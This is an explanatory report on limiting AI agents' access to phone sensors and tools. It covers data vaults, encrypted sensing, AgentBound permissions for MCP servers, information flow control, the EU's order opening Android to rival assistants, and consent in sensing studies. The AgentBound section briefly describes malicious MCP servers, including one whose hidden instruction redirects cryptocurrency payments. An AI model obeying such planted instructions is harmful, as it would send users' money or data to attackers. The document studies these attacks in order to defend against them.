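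Indicator lights give people the chance to stop a recording or to stop talking. They don't block anything themselves, and they take away almost none of the device's usefulness. In 2009, Shilton and colleagues already wanted sensing software on phones to show clearly when it was capturing data and to make capture easy to turn off. But an indicator helps only people who can see it and know what it means. Its reliability also depends on what controls it. Software draws the orange and green dots on a phone's screen, so an attacker who took over the operating system could presumably hide them, whereas a lamp wired into the camera's power supply comes on whenever the camera does.

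A physical switch or a sliding lens cover is the strongest of these limits, because it works even if an attacker controls all the software on the device. It is also the least selective. A closed lens cover blocks pictures of a whiteboard as well as a bedroom, leaves the microphone working, and cannot be opened remotely. A user who keeps it closed and opens it whenever the agent needs a picture is again approving every photograph by hand.

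### Processing on the device

Another approach restricts what leaves the device rather than what the sensor captures. The phone analyses the recording, sends only the result and discards the rest, much as exposure notification apps checked for risky contacts on the phone during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the neighbourhood noise campaign, phones could send a loudness figure for each street without sending the sound, which might include conversations.

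Processing data on the device is the most direct protection against secondary use, since a company cannot train a model on a recording it never received. Even so, a short answer such as "The user is at a clinic" can reveal a lot. Processing on the phone also uses its battery and requires software that can do the analysis there. Measuring loudness this way is easy. Answering an open question about a photograph is much harder, and an agent may have to send the photograph to a large model on a company's servers.

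### The personal data vault

The research group in Los Angeles designed the personal data vault for cases where some data has to leave the phone. The vault is a data store that the participant controls, and it sits between the phone and the researchers or companies that want the data.

Shilton and colleagues use the Personal Environmental Impact Report (PEIR), an application developed at their centre, as an example. PEIR records a phone's location every few seconds and infers whether its owner is walking, cycling, driving or on a bus. It combines this with data on weather and air quality to estimate the owner's carbon footprint and exposure to pollution. At first, the phone sent locations straight to PEIR's servers, and participants who wanted to keep a trip private had to remember to turn the application off.

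With a vault, the phone first sends its data to the vault, which can keep everything private by default. The participant then sets rules for each recipient. PEIR might receive data only between nine and five, only for car journeys, or only at the level of a zip code. An employee taking part in an office carbon challenge could share routes without the time of day, so the employer would not learn when they arrived. A filter applies these rules to the outgoing data. It can also hold back anything unusual, such as a trip late at night, until the participant decides whether to share it.

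In the most protective version, the vault does PEIR's calculations and sends only the results. An agent could use the same arrangement. To tell a friend when the user will reach a restaurant, it could request an arrival time from the vault without seeing the route.

Shilton and colleagues acknowledge that the vault does not control what recipients do with the data. They proposed a "TraceAudit", in which each service would report to the vault whenever it used the data or passed it on. A dishonest service could leave things out of its reports, so they also suggested outside auditors or regular certification. In their example, a participant deletes a visit to a liquor store from PEIR's database. The vault could have prevented PEIR from receiving the record of that visit, but once PEIR has it, the participant has to trust PEIR to delete it.

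Someone also has to run the vault, which holds a detailed record of a person's movements. Mun and colleagues wanted professional operators with no commercial interest in mining the data. But Shilton and colleagues had not found a business model that would pay for this, and mentioned universities, nonprofits and banks as possible hosts. The group later built a working prototype and tested it on data from two sensing applications. Similar products are now called personal data stores, and *Personal information management systems* questions how far they address people's concerns about data processing.

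### Matching reports without reading them

The operator of a data vault can usually read its contents. *Participatory Privacy* (De Cristofaro and Soriente, 2012) describes PEPSI, or Privacy-Enhanced Participatory Sensing Infrastructure, in which phones contribute readings and subscribers receive the kinds they have asked for. Encryption lets the server between them deliver the data without reading it. PEPSI is also meant to hide where the contributors are and what the subscribers want to know, both of which an ordinary server would learn.

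Suppose a cyclist wants pollution readings from Central Park.

1. The cyclist registers with a registration authority, which could be a phone manufacturer, and receives a decryption key for the label "pollution, Central Park". Phones that will contribute readings register too and receive a secret number.
2. The cyclist's software uses the key to compute a tag, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the label, and leaves the tag with the server.
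3. A phone in the park measures the pollution. It encrypts the reading, computes a tag from the same label with its own secret, and sends both to the server.
4. The server compares the tags. If they are identical, it forwards the encrypted reading to the cyclist.
5. The cyclist decrypts it.

The phone and the cyclist compute the same tag from different secrets, without ever having been in contact. They can do this because of a bilinear pairing, a function e such that e(aˣ, bʸ) = e(a, b)ˣʸ. The authority has a secret number s and gives every phone a second number z. Let g be a fixed public value and h a value that anyone can compute from the label. The phone has z and the public value gˢ, so it calculates e(gˢ, hᶻ). The cyclist has received hˢ and gᶻ, and calculates e(gᶻ, hˢ). Both results equal e(g, h)ˢᶻ. One scrambling function turns this number into the tag, and another turns it into the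 key that encrypts the reading. The server has neither z nor hˢ, so it can compare tags but cannot produce them.

All this adds very little overhead. On a Nokia N900, a phone with a 600 MHz processor, computing the tag and encrypting the reading took about 93 milliseconds per report. The tag added 160 bits to the message, and the server only had to compare tags.

The privacy guarantee in *Extended Capabilities for a Privacy-Enhanced Participatory Sensing Infrastructure (PEPSI)* (De Cristofaro and Soriente, 2013) depends on the server following the protocol, even if whoever runs it is curious about the data. A dishonest server could open false accounts, obtain keys for many labels and see which tags matched. It could also work with the registration authority to uncover subscriptions and reports. The mobile network operator cannot read the reports or subscriptions, but it can see a phone's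 identity and location because it needs both to connect the phone.

Günther, Manulis and Peter found a more serious weakness in *Privacy-Enhanced Participatory Sensing with Collusion Resistance and Data Aggregation* (2014). Every phone holds the same number z, so any phone can compute the tag and the key for any label. One person who registered as both a contributor and a subscriber could therefore subscribe to everything and read everyone's reports. Günther and colleagues repaired the design so that participants gain nothing by pooling their keys. They also let the server sum readings while they are still encrypted, so that a subscriber sees only the total. This summing works only for small values, such as temperatures, prices and noise levels.

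PEPSI works well when everyone knows in advance what kind of sensor reading they want. But an agent that has to interpret a picture needs access to it, and so does the company whose model interprets it. Encryption can keep others along the route from reading the data, but it cannot limit what the party holding the key does with it.

### AgentBound: phone permissions for an agent's tools

Agents often use tools written by developers the user doesn't know. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking agents to outside software. The program that provides the tools, called an MCP server, usually runs on the user's computer with all the access that the agent has. If the agent can read every file, a server installed only to look up the weather can read them too.

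In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) give MCP servers permissions similar to Android's. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from research papers, such as navigation, medical diagnosis and personal assistance, and listed the Android permissions each would need. Since MCP servers run mainly on desktop computers, they then compared the list with macOS's permission system, removed what applied only to phones, and added desktop functions such as running commands. The resulting permissions include access to files, network connections, the camera, the microphone, screen capture, location and the clipboard.

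Each MCP server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes its purpose and lists the capabilities it needs. When the agent starts the server, the user turns these general capabilities into specific permissions, such as reading one folder or contacting one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a closed compartment from which it can reach only what the manifest and the user have both allowed. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the program. The servers need no changes.

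Few developers would write manifests for existing servers by hand, so the team had language models draft them from source code for 296 of the most popular servers, which cost about $99. The team then checked the drafts in two ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers | 74% did not reply; 17.7% accepted the manifest, 4.2% rejected it, and 4.2% were still discussing it |
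| Compared 48 manifests with ones that two researchers wrote by hand | 787 of 816 entries agreed (96.4%); 28 manifests were identical |

The headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from the first check and appears to be based on 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. The comparison with handwritten manifests is stronger evidence. In 23 of its 29 disagreements, the language models had left out a capability. This is safer than including an unnecessary one, because it stops a tool from working rather than giving it access it shouldn't have.

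The team also ran AgentBound against malicious servers, most of them from two public collections. It blocked nine attacks, including one by a maps server whose code secretly replaced Google's address with the attacker's. The container allowed connections only to Google's address, so no data reached the attacker. AgentBound added a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each operation after that.

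AgentBound could not stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. In one, a server that provides the time carried a hidden instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attacker. The agent was allowed to make payments, so the attack did not violate the manifest. In the same way, an agent with permission to take photos and send messages could send a photo to the wrong person.

AgentBound so far does more to name sensor permissions than to enforce them. Bühler and colleagues implemented detailed limits for files, network addresses and system settings. On some systems a container can also get access to the camera or microphone, but that access is "all-or-nothing", with no cap on duration or number of pictures. Finer control would require a trusted companion app on the device. AgentBound also merges Android's precise and approximate location into one capability, so a weather tool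 cannot declare that it needs only the town.

The evaluation also provided little evidence about sensors. When the team drafted manifests using Android's full list of permissions, fewer than 2% of the servers seemed to need the camera or precise location, and inspection showed that even these permissions had been assigned by mistake. The servers were sending commands to a phone connected to the computer, which AgentBound classifies as permission to run commands. A user who approved that permission might not realise that it could include access to the phone's camera.

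### Following the data after it is read

Permissions control which data an agent may read, and information flow control governs where that data may go afterwards. Software labels each piece of data and each channel through which data can leave. The simplest version uses two labels, private and public, and stops private data from reaching a public channel. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a public chat has a lower label than an organisation's internal chat, and code blocks any transfer from a higher label to a lower one.

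Labels have to stay attached when data is processed, or an agent could remove them by summarising a private document. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which the agent's output inherits the restrictions on all its inputs. A label can also be a list of people who may see the data. Suppose the user and Maya may see the phone's location, while the user and a colleague may see the photo of the whiteboard. If the agent writes a message using both, only the user may receive it, because only the user is on both lists.

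A second kind of label records whether data is trustworthy. The user's own request is trusted, and an email from a stranger is not. Once the agent has read the email, its contents may influence anything the agent decides to do, so the system blocks consequential actions or refers them to the user. OpenClaw's gateway cannot distinguish a photo the user asked for from one triggered by a prompt injection, but the labels show whether the agent had read untrusted text first.

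Kolluri and colleagues allow data to reach people outside the list if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. Without this exception, users could not publish their own photographs. Because of the exception, the labels protect against outsiders more than against an agent that misunderstands its user.

Someone must first assign the labels. AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, has none, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) had to infer them from the task descriptions. A phone could automatically label every recording private. Automatically assigning a label that lets Maya see the location today but not tomorrow would be harder.

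Labels also tend to spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model reads its input as one stream of text that may come from many sources. Software cannot easily tell which part influenced the answer, so it has to assume that all of it did. After an hour's work, nearly everything an agent writes may be labelled private and untrusted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this "label creep" in simulations in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The loss of usefulness depended strongly on how a system's parts were connected and which tools each part had, but no arrangement prevented it entirely.

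Systems need declassification, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as the release of restricted data when a policy authorises it. Without it, even a message that the kettle has boiled could not leave the phone, because it would inherit the restricted label of the kitchen recording it was based on.

### A grant for the kettle

Suppose a user leaves a phone in the kitchen and messages the agent from a laptop in another room, "Tell me when the kettle boils." The request states a purpose and implies a recipient, but the user or the agent's designers have to supply the other terms of the grant. In the version below, a small program on the phone listens for the sound of boiling water, and the agent receives only its result.

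| Term | In this grant | What code can enforce | What rests on a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The phone's microphone, with no camera or location | The operating system refuses access to the other sensors | Very little |
| Purpose | To detect a boiling kettle | Only the detection program receives the sound | That the program listens for kettles and nothing else |
| Precision | One of two results: "boiled" or "time ran out" | The phone rejects any other output | That the program doesn't use the two results to signal something else |
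| Duration | Until the kettle boils, or ten minutes at most | A timer outside the agent's control turns off the microphone | Very little |
| Recipient | The user | The program has no network access; the phone sends the result to one fixed address | That the messaging service keeps the message to itself |
| Retention | Two seconds of sound in memory, constantly overwritten | The program cannot write to storage | Very little while the sound stays on the phone |
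| Further use | None | Nobody else has the sound to use | What the messaging service does with the result |

Code can enforce most of this grant because the task has a simple answer and the sound stays on the phone. Purpose is the hardest term to enforce directly, because an operating system can't check what a program is listening for. But it can restrict the program so tightly that listening for anything else would be almost pointless.

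If the phone sends the sound to a company's model for analysis, the operating system can still limit the microphone to ten minutes and the connection to one address. But the company then has ten minutes of sound from someone's kitchen, perhaps including a conversation. What it uses the sound for, how long it keeps it and what else it does with it all depend on what it has promised. The user would notice no difference from analysis on the phone, since in both cases the microphone indicator comes on and a message arrives when the water boils.

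Existing tools may not offer a grant this narrow. For example, OpenClaw's `camera.clip` command can record the sound of a kettle, but it also films the kitchen, and an agent would have to record several clips in a row.

### What strict limits cost

The usual objection to strict limits is that they stop an agent from doing its job, and there is evidence for this. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems with deterministic enforcement completed up to 30% fewer of the AgentDojo tasks, which cover banking, messaging, travel and office work, even when the systems weren't under attack.

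They also argue that the comparison was unfair. The tests counted a task as failed if a rule blocked the protected agent, but let the unprotected agent take any action, as if a user had approved every step. Real products ask users to approve consequential actions. A fairer measure is therefore how many approvals an agent needs to complete the same tasks. Information flow control helps here because it can show that many actions are safe, so the agent doesn't have to ask the user about them. Even a basic version reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

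Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of approvals further by giving the agent the rules so that it could take them into account when planning. Their agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a source once instead of approving each resulting action. If an email lists ten things to do, the user confirms the email and the agent carries out all ten. This saves nine prompts, but if the email also contains a malicious eleventh item that the user overlooks, the user has approved that too. Compared with an earlier system of the same kind, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals and completed up to 9% more tasks without human help.

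In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for agents that run commands on a computer. Their system runs each command in an isolated environment, records which files and websites it reads, and checks its effects before they become final. The system holds file changes in a temporary layer and discards them if the user refuses. It checks messages to other computers before they are sent, because they cannot be recalled.

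They compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a set of programming tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how useful the approvals were. Losing most of them may not matter much, since Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its programming agent approve about 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

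None of these experiments involved a microphone, a camera or a phone's location, so the figures may not carry over. Sensors should be easier to handle in one respect, because a phone can hold a photograph in temporary storage while software checks where it is about to go, as Flowsh does with files, and delete it if the check fails. The agent would lose a few seconds, but the photograph would never leave the device.

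How much users lose under a strict grant will probably depend most on the kind of task. Someone waiting for a kettle loses almost nothing, because they only want to know when it has boiled. Someone who asks an agent to listen out for an elderly parent wants to know about a fall, a cry for help or a tap left running, and perhaps about sounds that nobody thought to list. A detector limited to a few fixed results would miss some of these, and a model that could recognise the rest would need access to all the audio.

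## Who controls access: platform owners, regulators and app makers

The company that makes a phone's operating system largely decides whether an assistant can have access to all the audio. On Android that company is Google, which also makes Gemini, one of the assistants competing for this access. Google lets Gemini do things that other companies' assistants cannot, such as listen for a spoken name while the screen is off. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to share these abilities with its rivals. The order settles who may have deep access to Android phones in the European Union, but there is still a separate dispute over whether any assistant should have it. Many participants in that dispute have their own products to protect.

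### What Google has to open

The order rests on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give competitors free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to work out how this applied to AI on Android, and in April it sought public comment on draft measures in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*.

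The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes each of the 11 features the final version covers. One lets users start an assistant from the home button, and two concern AI models that run on the phone. The other eight largely determine what an assistant can sense and do.

| Feature | What other companies' assistants will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
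|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | Start when the user says a chosen phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user is in another app or away from the phone | No |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use screen contents, location and other signals to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
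| Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and have chosen to share | Yes |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or do-not-disturb | Yes |

A wake word, which the Commission calls a hotword, is a phrase such as "Hey Google" that starts an assistant without a touch. *A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026) explains how Android detects one. A small model on a low-power chip listens for anything that sounds like the phrase. The model runs in an isolated process that has no network connection and cannot pass on audio until the model finds a possible match. A stronger model on the main processor then checks the match. Nibeaudeau develops the Android app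 for Home Assistant, which is smart-home software, and advised the Commission during the proceedings.

Google did not let outside developers use the chip, so Home Assistant ran its own detector on the main processor. Battery use rose from roughly 1% to 15%. The app also needed full access to the microphone, which kept the microphone indicator on permanently. Users had to trust the app with audio that Google's design would have withheld from it. In this case, the restriction left people who preferred another assistant with less privacy than Gemini's users had.

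Google must make the features available in Android 18, the next major version, and no later than 1 August 2027. By Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028, it must also let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Someone could then ask Home Assistant to turn off the lights and Gemini to send a message, without choosing between them in the settings.

The Commission uses the term "ambient data" for the continuous live stream from a device's microphone, camera, screen and speakers, and lists sound detection and object recognition as uses. An assistant that listens out for an elderly parent or watches the doorstep for a parcel would need this kind of stream.

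Screen automation will give rivals access to what Google calls Computer Control, which only Google's own services can use so far. It lets an assistant work in a virtual window while the user does something else on the phone. This is more orderly than repurposing the accessibility interface, but the user doesn't see the assistant's taps unless they choose to look. Google's terms for rivals could determine whether an assistant may open the camera app in such a window and press the shutter.

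Background execution lets an assistant keep monitoring a doorstep, for example, when its app is off the screen. Google can still restrict what apps do in the background, but it has to apply the same rules to its own apps.

### Certification and the power to suspend

The April draft left Google little say over which companies received access. The final decision lets Google set eligibility conditions based on privacy, security and device integrity for the five restricted features in the table. Google must publish draft terms for consultation by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each applicant should get an answer within four weeks. An assistant developer that applies on the first day would therefore have an answer by the end of May, about two months before the deadline for the features.

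The Commission says that independent third parties, along with Google, handle certification. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, adds that Google approves those third parties, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm.

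Wake words and ambient data are not among the five restricted features, either in the Commission's own list or in Wolters Kluwer's account of paragraph 120 of the measures, which defines those features. An assistant that failed certification for screen automation could therefore still ask the user for a live stream from the camera. Suspension also applies only to the restricted features. If Google suspended an assistant for harming users, the assistant could no longer operate their apps, but Google would need another power to cut off its microphone access. Google has at least one such power in Play Protect, which can disable harmful apps remotely.

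As Nibeaudeau points out, Google can apply other safeguards to these two features by requiring the user's consent, showing an indicator and letting the user withdraw access from each service. Wake words are also protected by the isolated process, which works whether or not anybody trusts the assistant's maker. Ambient data has no equivalent protection because the feature exists to deliver the raw stream, so once the user has agreed, the device does not limit what the assistant listens for. A plausible reason for the exemption is that any Android app can already request the microphone and camera through a runtime permission, so requiring certification would have held an assistant to a stricter standard than a voice recorder app.

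The conditions for ambient data must also be the same for rivals as for Google. Google may not burden other assistants with extra steps or settings, so it can't show their users a warning that it doesn't show Gemini's users. Users will therefore be about as well protected from an unfamiliar company as they are from Google. According to Nibeaudeau, Google's own services have been using these capabilities without asking for approval, which would make equal treatment a low standard. As a minimum, however, the Commission requires that users can always decide whether an assistant they install gets access to a feature.

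Even for the restricted features, certification determines only which companies may receive access. It doesn't set the other terms of that access, such as how long an assistant may read the device's location or who receives the result.

### The case for equal access

The Commission's argument starts from how people use phones. Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and the economics think tank Bruegel (2026) notes that people generally carry only one phone. A company whose assistant cannot work properly on that phone has no other way to reach the phone's owner. Bruegel also argues that ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, and by then Gemini might have no serious rivals.

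On this view, competition can also help privacy. A user who doesn't want Google to process recordings from the kitchen needs an alternative that works as well as Gemini, and Home Assistant could not offer one while its detector drained the battery. The measures on AI models could also help, because they will let other assistants use the models already installed on Android phones or run their own under the same conditions as Google's. Those assistants could then analyse sound or pictures on the phone without sending them to a server. However, the list of features does not require this, and the April draft expressly allowed assistants to send user data to the cloud.

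The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes the safeguards as "robust". Users decide which assistants to install and what each may access. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies to whatever an assistant collects, so companies may use personal data only for specified purposes. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, also applies. When Google objected, Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*).

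The safeguards do not fully justify that reassurance. Consent protects users only if they understand what a continuous stream contains, which is doubtful. The GDPR mostly works after the event, when a regulator can fine a company for misusing a recording it has already heard.

### Google's and Apple's objections

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them. It says the decision gives outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" without that check. Google had objected similarly to the April draft, telling Reuters that the measures would "mandate access to sensitive hardware" (Beebom, *EU could soon force Google to share its most powerful Android AI*). In late September 2026 Google challenged the decision at the General Court in Luxembourg, according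 to The News International's *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026). The deadlines stand unless the court suspends or annuls the decision.

The objection about vetting is fairly weak for the five restricted features, since Google will set the conditions for them. It is stronger for ambient data, where the user's consent has to be the main safeguard. Google also complains that companies would receive data "without user knowledge or consent". That complaint is about a separate decision on sharing search data, although Nibeaudeau answers it as if it concerned Android.

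Apple (2026) made a more detailed case in its response to the consultation. The decision doesn't bind Apple, but Apple is not neutral, because it would strongly oppose similar measures for the iPhone. Its response also addressed the April draft, which did not yet include certification.

Much of Apple's argument concerns the microphone. Under the draft, an assistant's own app would confirm whether it had heard the wake word and then keep recording until the user finished the conversation. Apple argued that an app with both powers could in effect record without limit. Some developers might do so deliberately. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission warned makers of Android apps about code that listened for inaudible signals in television advertisements to log what people watched. Outsiders can also set off a device, as Burger King did in 2017 with a commercial that used the wake word for viewers'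 Google Home speakers. Ordinary speech or a television programme can also trigger a recording by accident. Apple expects this to happen more often if many apps listen at once for wake words chosen by users or developers.

The Federal Trade Commission's warning and the Burger King case aren't specific arguments against opening Android to rivals, since the warning concerned ordinary apps and the speakers were Google's own. Accidental triggers are a better argument, because how well the isolated process protects people depends on the choice of wake word. An assistant that responded to a common word would open the microphone many times a day, even if the isolated process worked as designed.

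Apple proposes instead to put a trusted agent inside the operating system. Other assistants would send it requests, and it would carry out those that matched what the user wanted. For the dinner with Maya, a rival assistant would get an arrival time but not the location. Apple argues that the rival could still be as convenient to start and compete on the quality of its AI without direct access to the sensors.

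Apple's intermediary resembles the personal data vault, but the vault's designers wanted an operator with no commercial interest in the data, and Apple has an assistant of its own. Apple could decide that a competitor's request wasn't what the user meant. The intermediary would probably be a language model, since it has to interpret what users want, and attackers could try to mislead it as they could any other language model.

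Apple also complained that the Commission had not meaningfully involved the EU's data protection board or its cybersecurity agency. Privacy regulators have their own forum, the Global Privacy Assembly, whose subjects in 2026 included AI and smart glasses, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). But the rules for assistants on Android came from a competition law.

Google and Apple both have reasons to present competition as a danger. Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* recommends "a hefty dose of skepticism" towards Google's warnings about search data because of Google's conflict of interest. The article also reports that Apple withheld its latest Siri AI update from Europe and blamed the European Commission for refusing to discuss privacy-preserving solutions. A conflict of interest is a reason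 to check a company's technical claims, but some of these claims hold up. For example, it is risky to give a careless company access to a raw microphone stream.

### Does certification hand control back to Google?

Some critics object to the final decision for the opposite reason. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, certification returns control to the company the DMA was meant to restrain. The five restricted features let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act in other apps, which is much of what makes it useful. A rival can't match Gemini on these features without a certificate, and Google, which owns Gemini, sets the terms for getting one.

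Those terms may be hard to test. The measures allow Google to ask whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and whether it has advanced reasoning capabilities. There is no simple test for adequate hardening, as there is for whether an app holds the camera permission. An assistant built on a language model will sometimes follow a malicious instruction, so somebody has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Google will have a large part in that decision, which affects products that compete with its own. The reasoning requirement might also favour general assistants over narrow ones, which are easier to confine to a single purpose. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

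The suspension power raises the same concern. The measures require consistent evidence but do not specify how strong it must be, and Google assembles that evidence. According to the analysis, Google's automated tools for disabling apps have a record of false alarms.

The Commission was much stricter with Apple in a March 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It held that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from access, and that distrust of outside companies did not justify limiting access because nobody could verify it independently. It also read the DMA's exception narrowly. The exception lets gatekeepers take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the "integrity" of their systems, which the Commission distinguished from security and privacy in general. Android's certification scheme covers integrity, security and privacy. According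 to the analysis, the most likely explanation for the difference is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones and other accessories.

That distinction seems sensible, since a pair of headphones cannot read an email and decide to forward it. The greater risk justifies stricter checks, but it does not settle who should carry them out. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (April 2026), a think-tank briefing that is otherwise critical of the Commission, proposed giving all apps basic access and requiring certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deep access to the system. Tying certification to public law would leave Google less room to write the conditions itself, though a general security standard might not test how an agent behaves when a web page is designed to mislead it.

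Outsiders will also find it harder to see whether Google complies. The draft required public versions of all Google's progress reports, including monthly ones. The final measures require a public version only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. They also name fewer programming interfaces that developers could test for themselves. The Commission will have to compare how well Gemini and its rivals work in practice, and it has limited staff for this.

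### Refusing system-level access

The Commission, Google and the critics of certification disagree about which assistants should have deep access. A more restrictive view is that no assistant should have it, including Gemini.

One of Apple's arguments supports this view, although Apple doesn't take it that far. Apple points out that encryption cannot protect data from a program that already has privileged access to it. An encrypted messenger prevents anyone between two phones from reading a message, but the message still has to appear on the screen. An assistant that receives the screen as ambient data can read it there, and if the assistant's model runs on a server, the text leaves the phone again. The other people in the conversation have had no say in this.

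Deep access also weakens the sandbox around each app. If one assistant can read the screen, use the microphone and operate every app, an attacker only has to mislead that assistant to reach all of them. Certification can make this less likely, but a certified assistant still has all of that access if it fails.

The DMA appears to allow such a refusal. Rivals are entitled to the same access as Google's own services, so if Gemini received no live microphone stream, they would not be entitled to one either. The proceedings covered whether other assistants had as much access as Gemini, but not whether Gemini had too much.

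A ban would seriously harm some people, since those who cannot see the screen or use their hands may depend on an assistant that reads the screen and operates the device for them. It may also fail to keep developers out. When Home Assistant was refused access, it asked for full microphone access instead, and many automation tools turned to the accessibility interface. A ban would have to close these routes too, including some that disabled people rely on.

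### Leaving the decision to each app

A less drastic option is to allow an assistant into an app only if the app's maker agrees. Two of the 11 features, structured integration and centralised access, work this way. Structured integration lets assistants carry out only tasks that both the app and the user have made available, and centralised access covers only data that both have chosen to share. For example, a bank could let assistants check a balance but not make a payment. Google has less freedom with its own products because it must open several of them, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps.

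Letting developers decide whether each app admits assistants addresses one of Apple's warnings about the draft. Apple expected that developers who lost control over who could read their data would stop storing it where assistants could find it. Developers who keep that control have a reason to keep sharing, but they may also use it for commercial ends. A delivery company might refuse all assistants because it wants customers to see its advertisements, and users would then have to place every order by hand.

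Screen automation could undo much of this protection. The Commission's description of it requires the user's consent but does not mention the app maker's. If the bank offers no payment function, an assistant might open the banking app in its virtual window and make the payment there. Google could use its certification terms to let app makers refuse this. The operating system can also prevent an assistant from seeing sensitive screens, which Apple recommends.

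App makers' consent does little to limit access to the sensors themselves. A messaging app can refuse to share its messages, and a banking app can refuse to share its payments, but the sound in a kitchen doesn't belong to any app. When an assistant requests the live microphone stream, Android asks only the phone's owner for permission.

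## Whether people can give informed consent to sensing

When Android leaves the decision to the phone's owner, a lot depends on whether the owner understands the question. Informed consent means agreeing to something while knowing what it involves, which for a sensor includes what the device will record, what others could work out from the recording, and who will receive it. Participatory sensing projects spent years trying to get this kind of consent from volunteers. Other researchers have tested how phone users and people supervising agents respond to permission requests, with mostly discouraging results.

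### What the projects told their volunteers

*Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (Stopczynski, Pietri and colleagues, 2014), a guide for researchers, reviewed how earlier studies had obtained consent. Most had not published their procedures. The others used paper or online forms, or had participants accept terms of use while installing an app. Consent was usually all or nothing, although some studies let people skip survey questions or optional parts. Once participants had consented, researchers could generally analyse, alter or redistribute the data within the agreed terms, provided they removed the obvious identifiers.

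Reality Mining, one of the best-known early sensing projects, is also one of the least documented on consent. It began in 2004 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where staff and students carried Nokia phones that recorded their social patterns. Stopczynski and colleagues report in their guide that participants agreed through a form that set out their rights, but they do not specify what data participants could later see or delete.

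Nokia's own campaign in Lausanne, Switzerland, gave participants more control. Kiukkonen, Blom and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards rich mobile phone datasets* that 168 people had joined so far, each after an individual session at the research team's premises. They filled in consent forms, received a Nokia N95 to use as their main phone, and saw the websites where they could look up their own data. The team told them that they owned this data, could delete some or all of it, and could leave at any time. Only with their specific consent did the phone record sound, sampling 30 seconds every ten minutes during the day and obscuring it so that nobody could recover a conversation.

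The Copenhagen Networks Study gave phones to students at the Technical University of Denmark, about 200 in 2012 and 1,000 in 2013. The phones recorded location, calls, text messages and which other phones were nearby. *Measuring large-scale social networks with high resolution* (2014) describes an online consent form in Danish that covered the study's purpose, who was responsible for it, and the participants' rights and obligations. From 2013, students also had a page that listed the studies they had joined and the apps that could add to or read their data, and let them change these authorisations. They could view all their data through the same interface as the researchers. Sharing Facebook data was optional, and permission expired after 60 days unless the student renewed it. *Using Smartphones to Study Vaccination Decisions in the Wild* (2024), which appears to draw on the same project,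 adds that every participant could withdraw and have their data deleted.

The Copenhagen team measured privacy by the gap between what participants understood and agreed to and what actually happened to their data. Good tools can narrow this gap only if people use them. The students rarely asked about privacy and "tended to accept any terms presented to them". Taking part also got them a smartphone for a small deposit, which gave them something other than privacy to think about, and in 2012 whole degree programmes competed to be chosen. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence of understanding, though none of this makes the students' consent invalid.

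Even a student who read everything could have overestimated how much privacy the controls gave them. The team deliberately collected similar information in several ways so that one source could fill gaps in another. For example, the study used Bluetooth to detect nearby phones, but if a student turned it off, the researchers could still estimate who was nearby by comparing the Wi-Fi networks that each phone picked up.

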